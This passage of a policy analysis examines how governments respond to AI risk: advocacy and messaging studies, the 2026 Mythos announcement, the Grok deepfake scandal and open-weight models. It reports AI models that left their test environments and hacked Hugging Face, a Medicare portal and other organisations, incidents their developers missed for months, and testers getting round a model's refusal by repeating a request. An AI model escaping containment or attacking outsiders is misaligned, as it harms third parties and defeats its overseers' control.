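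For evidence about the wider debate, Segerie's team searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, or 34%. Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned a takeover.

A word search misses people who describe the same danger in other terms. One reader used an AI model to go through all 1,534 submissions and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie then reread the 64 that his own tool had marked as discussing AI systems with goals of their own, and judged that only about nine mentioned extinction or humanity permanently losing power.

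Segerie attributes the low numbers partly to ignorance and partly to tact. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation without naming any specific risk, because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

A third possibility is that people have heard the argument and reject it. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, thought so after the AI summit in Delhi. Ball found that talking about very powerful AI is slightly discrediting in global policy circles, because people hear "AGI" as an American idea that serves American interests. Even so, Ball changed some minds there with the help of a report.

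Each explanation calls for a different remedy. A briefing helps someone who has never heard the case, but does little for an organisation that already agrees and is afraid to say so. People who distrust American companies may need to hear the case from someone with no connection to those companies. Segerie's evidence can't show how many of his 1,000 people are in each position.

He cites a count of roughly 200 full-time researchers in American AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 to one, and would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates for every researcher. Some shift toward advocacy seems reasonable if proposals are waiting for a sponsor. But it could go too far. In the Schiff documents, officials often accepted the concern but had no method for acting on it, and developing one takes research.

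### What persuades people?

The only large experiment on legislators and AI found encouraging signs of interest. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly sent each office one of six versions, which told a story, gave expert information or only described the think tank, with an emphasis on either ethics or competition. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

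Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% compared with the plain description, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to matter. One story, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Emails about ethics drew as much engagement as those about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

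States that had not yet legislated on AI responded more, as did legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Legislatures with few staff responded less, though they presumably need the help most. The experiment measured only attention. A legislator who clicks on a link may read two sentences and close the page, and nobody tracked what the offices believed or how they voted afterwards.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 warning messages, three on each of six themes, in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

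A forced choice of this kind only ranks the messages. It can't show whether the losing messages persuaded anyone, or whether the winning ones would have led people to write to their representative. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter. ControlAI's experience also suggests that politicians may respond differently from the public. A 45-minute conversation gives more time to explain a strange idea than a single sentence in a survey.

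Segerie cites a well-known line of research on doorstep campaigning. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, ran three experiments in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories, exclusionary attitudes to immigrants fell by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. The two experiments on transgender people produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

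An effect of 0.08 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Segerie concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff, who has 20 other priorities, will achieve almost nothing, and that policymakers need to hear the same message many times from independent people.

He may be too pessimistic about the first meeting. Kalla and Broockman chose subjects on which Americans have strong and settled views, whereas most of the politicians García Martínez met had hardly any view of AI. Repetition may well help, but these experiments did not test it. A group such as ControlAI could learn much more with little effort by choosing at random which offices to contact first, then comparing the statements and votes of the two sets of politicians.

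### How the first window closed

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that safety advocates attempted more than the policy window allowed in the two years after ChatGPT's release. California's safety bill, SB 1047, had failed and left an organised opposition. President Biden's executive order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act but used up much of its political goodwill. Britain was the exception, as its new government mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

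Leicht, who worked on AI policy at a think tank, blames timing for much of this. Rules against future dangers impose paperwork and costs immediately but bring no noticeable benefit at first, so they draw opposition faster than support. Advocates also had to describe frightening possibilities to justify strict rules. They hedged carefully, but their caveats were left out of short meetings and news reports. Some decision-makers got an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make biological weapons, and the advocates lost credibility when later tests found only limited danger.

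Their allies caused trouble too. When the actors' union endorsed SB 1047, for example, opponents could present the bill as an attempt to slow the use of AI and protect jobs. Leicht would have used the window to set up government safety institutes instead. Founding these provokes little opposition, and they can build up knowledge and a reputation to draw on when the next window opens.

Events since then have mostly supported that advice. For example, Britain's institute was ready when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived. But governments can also narrow an institute's job. Leicht is also too critical of the early push for binding rules, at least in Europe. The European Commission can now enforce rules on general-purpose models because legislators added them to the AI Act during that first window, an addition Leicht also calls valuable. Leicht accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker if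 dangerous abilities appear suddenly, before people have seen medium-sized harms.

What decision-makers learn about AI soon goes out of date. The best models' time horizon rose from a few minutes to about an hour between the Insight Forums and the end of the British briefings, and it has grown many times over since. A politician who remembers only what AI could not do at the time of the meeting is now badly mistaken about its abilities, but may still feel well informed.

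To address this, García Martínez would keep about 80% of a briefing the same and use the rest to try out new examples. The stable part should explain how developers make AI systems and why they have trouble predicting them, because both have changed much less than what the systems can do. Similarly, Segerie argues that a minister who adopts a recommendation without understanding the reason for it can't defend it when it becomes inconvenient, or adapt it when the technology changes.

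Officials do not always learn about AI's risks from seeing newer models, either. After Mythos, officials in ministers' offices asked Segerie whether it was just hype. Some accepted that it made hacking more dangerous but drew no broader conclusions.

### Could education make things worse?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has written about how movements defeat their own aims, argues that raising awareness can backfire when advocates have no concrete proposals. People who become convinced that AI will be immensely powerful want to act, and without a better option they may join the race to build it, as OpenAI's founders did.

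Segerie replies that proposals now exist, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which officials need political support to enforce. That deals with only part of the problem, because a minister can read every proposal and still decide that the safest course is to have the most powerful AI first. For example, Segerie says that Mythos prompted a strong push in Europe for AI that does not depend on foreign companies, and that safety seemed to him to become an even lower priority. He also complains that safety advocates ask for many different things, while industry lobbyists mostly agree on wanting less regulation.

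Education can also fix attention on the wrong risk, as in Leicht's example of biological weapons. Messages about jobs and children could do the same. They may win over many more people than talk of extinction, but legislators they persuade will probably write bills about jobs or children. Segerie notes that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda of the last G7 meeting, and that the ministers' declaration left out loss of control. Protecting children is worth doing for its own sake, but it will do little about an AI system that its developers cannot shut down.

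Ball adds that governments which act early on a mistaken picture may lock it into law. Segerie answers that doing nothing is far more dangerous if the chance of an AI takeover is anything like 50%. The arithmetic is right, but it will only convince people who already accept a probability near that. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably worry more about a bad law. The two sides would find it easier to agree on measures that would also help show which of them is right, such as compulsory incident reports and outside tests.

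The last objection is that companies will always do more of the educating. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that Segerie cites, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten. The AI Act was then in its final negotiations, so these meetings could affect its text.

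Some of the imbalance is defensible, since companies know most about their own systems and have to carry out the rules. The number of meetings is also a crude measure of influence, and the EU still adopted the Act the following year. But officials who hear seven times as much from companies as from civil society will find it hard to notice what the companies leave out. Several of the British politicians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

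Advocates also don't need industry's budget to meet decision-makers. García Martínez got many of her meetings by emailing politicians who had shown no interest in AI, and emailing again when they did not answer. Nobody was angry about the reminders, and some thanked her for them. Segerie guesses that perhaps five people do this work in France, which has a national AI industry and a large role in European policy.

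## Do accidents and near misses make governments act sooner?

In 2026, alarming events got officials' attention within days, but by December Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The orders AI companies had to obey came from agencies using powers they already held, and the strictest order lasted 18 days.

### Regulation written in blood

People who work on safety often say that regulation is written in blood, meaning that governments create rules and institutions only after people have died. The American medicines law of 1938 fits the saying, but the recombinant DNA guidelines did not follow an accident. In AI, people hope for a *warning shot*, a smaller disaster or near miss that alerts everyone before a much larger disaster.

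*Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares accidents and near misses to a worrying blood test. Its author knew that a bad diet was risky, but changed it only when a routine test at work made the risk feel real, and then did so almost immediately. The comparison is imperfect because a legislature, unlike a person changing their own diet, needs its members to agree before it can change a law.

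In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem and can lead to new policy. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Birkland's later paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. It is only "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event mattered until they have seen its effects, which Birkland looks for over the next two years.

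On this account, advocates of change know that attention to an event will fade, so they present it as proof that existing policy failed and attach a proposal they already had. Their opponents try to slow the process until people start to think about the costs. Birkland concludes that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up a change already under way, but does not guarantee either. Birkland's earlier work assumed that events taught policymakers about the real problem. The 2019 paper is more doubtful, because a big event becomes a symbol and each group gives it the meaning that best suits its policies.

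After a crisis, people who already have a proposal ready have an advantage. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, gives three American examples. Congress passed the bank rescue of 2008 within days, largely on the basis of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, old surveillance proposals became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks. A law on reporting cyberattacks came about 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public in December 2020, and drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the disclosure. Because all three are successes, they don't show how often prepared proposals fail to become law after a crisis. All three proposals also came through people inside government, which is less encouraging for campaigners.

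### Why a warning can fail

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore objects to hoping for a disaster when the aim is to prevent one, and also thinks the hope is mistaken.

Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, many people have settled on a different explanation or stopped following the story. The next similar event worries them less, because they have already heard about one like it.

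Elmore argues that a warning works only if people already believe such an event would show that AI is dangerous, can recognise it quickly when it happens, and see an appropriate next step. ChatGPT met all three conditions for Elmore, who had followed the debate over whether machines could master language. Within months, Elmore left a job in another field to start PauseAI US. By contrast, Elmore says safety researchers had long agreed they would want to stop everything if they caught a model deceiving its developers. When an Anthropic experiment found something of the kind, they argued about whether it counted.

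The theory is hard to test, because after any failed warning someone can say that the public was unprepared. Elmore also claims that the benefit of a warning will be directly proportional to the work done beforehand, but offers only examples. One reader replied that campaigners who expect sudden opportunities should act a little differently from those who expect slow progress, for instance by keeping finished proposals ready and protecting their credibility. Elmore agreed, but said that someone still has to do the slow persuasion first.

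Elmore and Birkland agree that an event has little effect on its own, but they differ on what else is needed. Elmore stresses what the public believes, while Birkland pays more attention to the contest among organised groups. The events of 2026 allow a rough test of both views.

### What followed the events of 2026

The table counts days from when each event, or its cause, became public.

| Event | Official response | Days | Did it bind AI companies? |
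|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous to release (7 April) | Treasury and Federal Reserve call in bank heads (7 April) | 0 | No |
| Mythos | President signs an executive order (2 June) | 56 | No, only federal agencies |
| Mythos | Trahan and Obernolte introduce a testing bill (23 July) | 107 | No, Congress has not passed it |
| Warning about the safeguards on two newer Anthropic models | Commerce Department requires export licences (12 June) | Unclear | Yes, until 30 June |
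| OpenAI says its models breached Hugging Face (21 July) | The same testing bill (23 July) | 2 | No |
| Hugging Face breach | Senator Hawley writes to OpenAI (9 September) | 50 | No |
| Safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas (mid-October) | About 86 from OpenAI's disclosure | Yes, to hand over information |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal (June) | Government plans tighter rules (by November) | About three months passed before officials knew | No |

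The Mythos announcement had the quickest effect. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies so that they could fix weaknesses in important software first. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of the largest American banks that day. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later.

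After reading about Mythos, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, crossed the House floor to share her alarm with Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI. They soon drafted a bill to require safety testing, but Trahan told The New York Times (in a report also carried by The Indian Express) that few colleagues felt the same urgency. In May, 35 members of Congress signed a letter that imposed no obligations. Several developers also agreed that month to give the government's testing centre early access to their models, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

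### The June executive order

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but postponed it that day because he thought parts of it would endanger America's lead over China. His administration had reportedly considered compulsory reviews of new models and then dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

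The version he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under one clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. The order did bind federal agencies, giving them 30 days to start strengthening their own defences and 60 days to design the voluntary reviews.

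The agencies nearly met the second deadline. Officials went through the draft with AI companies on 4 August, 63 days after the signing, but the White House had no plans to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the draft did not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. The draft also left out open models, which is a serious omission because review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall afterwards.

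A company can also ignore a voluntary review whenever it becomes inconvenient. Even so, this was a real change for an administration that had begun by revoking its predecessor's order on AI. Mythos probably caused much of that change, and the case fits well with Birkland's modest claim that events can speed up or unblock a decision.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everybody (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Cybersecurity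 News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

No other official act that year constrained an American AI company so quickly. The department could issue it without a new law because export controls already existed. But export controls are a crude tool for this purpose. They govern who may use a model and where, and don't require a company to test it.

### After the Hugging Face breach

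During testing, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Trahan, Obernolte and four colleagues introduced their bill, by then called the FRONTIER Act. One of the colleagues, Republican Erin Houchin, cited the breach in the statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

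The sponsors introduced the bill two days after the breach, but they had been working on it since April. They had published a draft on 4 June, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The breach gave them a good argument for a bill they were going to introduce anyway. House leaders sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and as of 9 September LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action.

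The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives large developers a year from enactment to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it, those duties would not have started until July 2027.

Other members of Congress asked for information. On 10 August, 19 House members wrote to the Speaker asking for hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) pointed out in the letter that Anthropic's models had also left their test environments and hacked other organisations, in three incidents that the company had missed for months. In September, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the breach and set a deadline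 of 1 October. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but the company doesn't have to answer it as it would a subpoena.

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, did have that power. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that in October the commission confirmed it had sent subpoenas to both companies, using its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. It had opened the investigation over the summer. This counts as a substantive response under Liu's rule that a formal regulatory review ends a governance lag. But a subpoena only requires a company to hand over information, and the commission would have to do more to make a developer change how it tests its models.

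### Why the breach fell into a gap in European law

The European Union's AI Act covered general-purpose models, but it didn't clearly cover this case. Under Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in an analysis of the Act, the law "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI was testing its models at the time, and it said the main one was a research model it never meant to release.

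Apollo Research argues that the Act probably applies once a company starts using a model internally, even if it doesn't sell it. That reading would bring many unreleased models under the law. It would help less with a model that its developer is still testing, as OpenAI was.

The exemption makes sense as long as a test stays inside the company. Legislators wanted researchers to be free to experiment, and a faulty product normally can't hurt customers before it is sold. But an AI agent that gets out can hurt an outsider during the test itself. In this case, the harm date came before the law applied to the model.

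Timing was also a problem, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August, 20 days after the attack ended. "We got lucky this time," Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web. She called the breach a clear warning shot on two of the four systemic risks the Commission has identified.

The FRONTIER Act would cover this kind of failure better, at least on paper. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it. The breach was far below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. But the bill separately classifies losing control of a model as a critical safety incident.

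### Did people recognise the warnings?

The confusion Elmore imagined mostly didn't occur in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the cause 12 days after the attack began, and members of both parties accepted the explanation.

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Governments can't treat an event as a warning until they know it has happened. The three-month delay is an example of what Liu calls observational lag, as is the longer period in which Anthropic missed its own incidents. In all these cases, officials depended on a company to notice what its models had done and then admit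 it.

People disagreed much more about the next step. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the breach proved that safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI argued that models skilled at hacking could help security teams. According to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, Obernolte wanted more resources for the government's testing centre, while Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach in support of compulsory shutdown switches. Dozens of campaign groups wanted an investigation and enforceable testing standards. Some of these ideas are compatible, but nearly everyone saw the breach as a reason to do what they already favoured, much as Birkland would predict.

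Mythos produced a faster response than the breach even though it had harmed nobody, and Elmore's conditions may explain why. Bankers and officials already believed that a serious cyberattack could damage the financial system, and Anthropic told them plainly what the model could do. The obvious next step was to find and repair the weak points in important software. After the breach, people had to decide what to do about AI systems that escape from tests, and few politicians had an answer ready. Two events are far too few to prove the theory, and Anthropic had also talked to US officials about Mythos before announcing it, which would have sped up the response anyway.

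An accident may not be the best kind of warning. The most serious attempt at a Senate compromise, between the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that, according to people who knew about the talks, the main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon told politicians what to be afraid of, which they had been left to work out for themselves after the breach. The breach might still have made his warning easier to believe.

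### A warning about hacking

The American government treated Mythos largely as a cybersecurity problem. Under the June order, the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review based on their hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order does not mention biological weapons or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

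The proposals addressed more than hacking. The FRONTIER Act covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that evade their developer's control, and the May testing agreements include biological risks. The narrow focus on hacking was therefore mainly in the executive order, which was the part that took effect.

It was reasonable to start there, since Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, while experts still disagree about how much AI helps people make biological weapons. But an event mostly convinces people of dangers that resemble it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that many people are waiting for more evidence partly because the harms AI does now are so unlike the ones the paper's authors fear. A break-in at a technology company still bears little resemblance to those harms. Elmore would teach people a general view of AI risk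 rather than particular scenarios, so that they could recognise an unfamiliar danger. The response to Mythos suggests that such teaching matters for officials as well as the public.

### Is eight months long enough to judge?

It is too early to conclude from 2026 alone that warnings don't lead to laws. Eight months passed between the Mythos announcement and early December, and Birkland allows two years for an event to show its effects. Congress took about 15 months to pass the reporting law that followed SolarWinds, and the medicines law of 1938 came the year after the poisonings.

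The midterm elections were another obstacle, since some members told Trahan they wanted to leave such a technical subject until after November. The election results may help the bill's supporters, because the incoming Democratic majority in the House has been planning a special AI committee with subpoena power.

But the elections explain only part of the delay. Other members did not want to restrict an industry that the president wished to leave alone, and AI companies lobbied hard. The draft bill drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Congress has also repeatedly let a bipartisan bill on children's online safety stall, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). And because Americans elect a new House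 every two years, another election will usually be close enough to serve as a reason to wait.

California passed two binding AI safety laws in 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed shortly before mid-September. It is hard to say how much the summer's incidents contributed. One law sets a date of January 2028 for the state to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. The other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029.

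Birkland's two-year window may be a fair test of a political theory, but AI could advance a great deal in that time. A federal law passed in July 2028 would still fall within two years of the Hugging Face breach. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would by then complete tasks about 100 times as long as they could at the time of the breach.

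## Which harms are already being done and are hard to undo?

Deaths linked to chatbots are the most permanent harm that people already attribute to AI. The release of dangerous model weights and the spread of fake sexual images are the next hardest to undo. Countries and companies could still end their dependence on AI data centres and services, though at a rising cost. Nobody has yet shown that AI does lasting damage to students' learning.

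### How to grade a harm

To judge how permanent a harm is, it helps to ask whether anyone can undo it, who could, and how fast the cost of undoing it rises. A remedy that one company can carry out is much more reliable than one that needs thousands of strangers to cooperate. If the cost rises quickly, a regulator who acts a month late may find the remedy unaffordable.

Reversing an activity is different from preventing or undoing the harm it causes. A company can withdraw a chatbot feature in a day, which prevents new injuries but does nothing about the old ones. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are released, but people may still be able to prevent some of the damage.

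The table ranks the cases from most to least permanent.

| Case | Can anyone undo it? | Who? | How fast does the cost rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | No | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Released model weights | No | Nobody, though defenders can limit the damage | Recall becomes impossible once strangers have copies |
| Fake sexual images | Only partly | Websites, for the copies they host | With every new copy, often within hours |
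| Data centres and power supply | Yes, at great expense | Owners and governments | Over years, as construction goes ahead |
| Reliance on AI services | Usually | Users, if they have an alternative | Nobody has measured it well |
| Lost learning | Probably | Students and teachers | Unknown |

### Deaths linked to chatbots

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links some deaths to chatbots. These deaths cannot be undone, but the chatbots' role in them is less certain, because someone who confides in a chatbot may already be seriously ill and might have died even without using it.

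The large number of chatbot users increases both the potential harm and the difficulty of measuring it. According to the panel, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. If chatbots killed only one user in ten million each year, more than 100 people would die annually. But many people who die of unrelated causes will also have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand. To separate these deaths from those chatbots caused, researchers would need to compare users with non-users at similar risk.

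Some AI tools may help people who are struggling. A Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, published in November 2026, cites university studies in which tools designed for well-being improved resilience and social connection. The studies found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress, so they are weak evidence that chatbots save lives. A better counter-argument is that the cause is easy to correct, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change how it responds to every user at once. Prompt action could therefore prevent later deaths, though it cannot reverse earlier ones.

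### Why nobody can recall a released model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its trained parameters) can run the model on their own or rented computers without contacting the developer again. The copies still work even if the developer deletes the original.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards for everyone or withdraw the model. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse this easily. In the institute's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

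The time institutions have to prepare depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, which only their developers can run. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects several of the group's estimates of this gap, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 tests.

| Source | What it measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
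| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |

Open models may do better on public tests because their developers can prepare for them, in which case the longer estimate is closer to the truth. Even so, ten months is less than the year that the FRONTIER Act would give developers to publish a safety plan, and much less than the 18 months the UN spent setting up its scientific panel. An institution that already has staff and powers could do a good deal in that time, but one that starts to form when a closed model gains a dangerous ability will probably be too late.

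Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so a gap of six to seven months would mean that anyone could download a similar model by October or November. But the institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match Mythos's unusually large jump in ability.

Hardware requirements give institutions a little more time. The best open models are too large for most home computers, so a company that rents out computing power could refuse to run one. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Renting computing power is also cheap. The British institute estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the best open model it tested, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models that performed similarly.

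Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have nearly caught up. This is a good reason not to rely on restricting one company's model, but a six-month lead is still useful if defenders spend it repairing their systems. They will also have to deliver the repairs quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users.

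Open models also have benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to anyone, and safety researchers can study its internal workings. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

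For most models released so far, few people would want a recall even if it were possible. A release that cannot be undone is a problem when the model has an ability that defenders cannot counter. Defenders can repair software, so a given model should become less useful to hackers over the years, but they have no comparable repair for a biological weapon.

### From Grok to the European ban

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, which he had made with Grok, the chatbot on his social network X. Users then asked Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and it posted the results on X, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

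The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that about 23,000 of these showed children. The second estimate is higher partly because it covers more days and includes men and children.

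A website can delete its copy of an image, but anyone who has saved the image can post it again, and the victim can't know how many people have saved it. In January xAI, the company that makes Grok, announced restrictions, but in June Wired reporters still found dozens of sexual images of famous women on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A private person has much less chance of removing an image from other people's websites and phones.

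The scandal is a useful case for measuring governance lag because the harm was obvious and hardly anyone defended it. The table counts days from the start of the flood.

| Date | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2026 | X first restricts the feature | 8 |
| 26 January | European Commission opens an investigation | 26 |
| 7 May | EU negotiators agree to ban such tools | 127 |
| 16 June | European Parliament approves the ban | 167 |
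| 27 July | The law containing the ban enters into force | 208 |
| 2 December | The ban applies | 336 |

Legislators took 127 days to agree on the ban and another 81 to adopt it formally. They then gave companies 128 days to comply, more than a third of the total. This was still quick for the EU, partly because the Parliament and national governments could add the ban to a law they were already negotiating. The Commission had proposed that law, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, six weeks before the scandal (ComplexDiscovery, *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026).

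By Liu's rule, the lag ended after only 26 days, when the Commission opened its investigation, but it was still investigating in December. The Commission was using the Digital Services Act, an existing EU law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another law when it has not enforced this one.

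The criticism of enforcement is fair, but the older law left a gap. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, explain that it covers sexual images made with AI without a person's consent only when people share them on an online platform. The new ban also prohibits companies from selling AI systems that are designed to make such images or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever limit applies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

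The lag was also longer than it looks when counted from the Grok scandal. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of the technology to 2017, about nine years before the ban. Ten of the leading websites devoted solely to "nudifying" images received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). That month, the European Commission was already asking Apple and Google how they dealt with such apps. Officials knew about the problem, but only a scandal involving a famous chatbot led to a ban.

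### Did the ban work?

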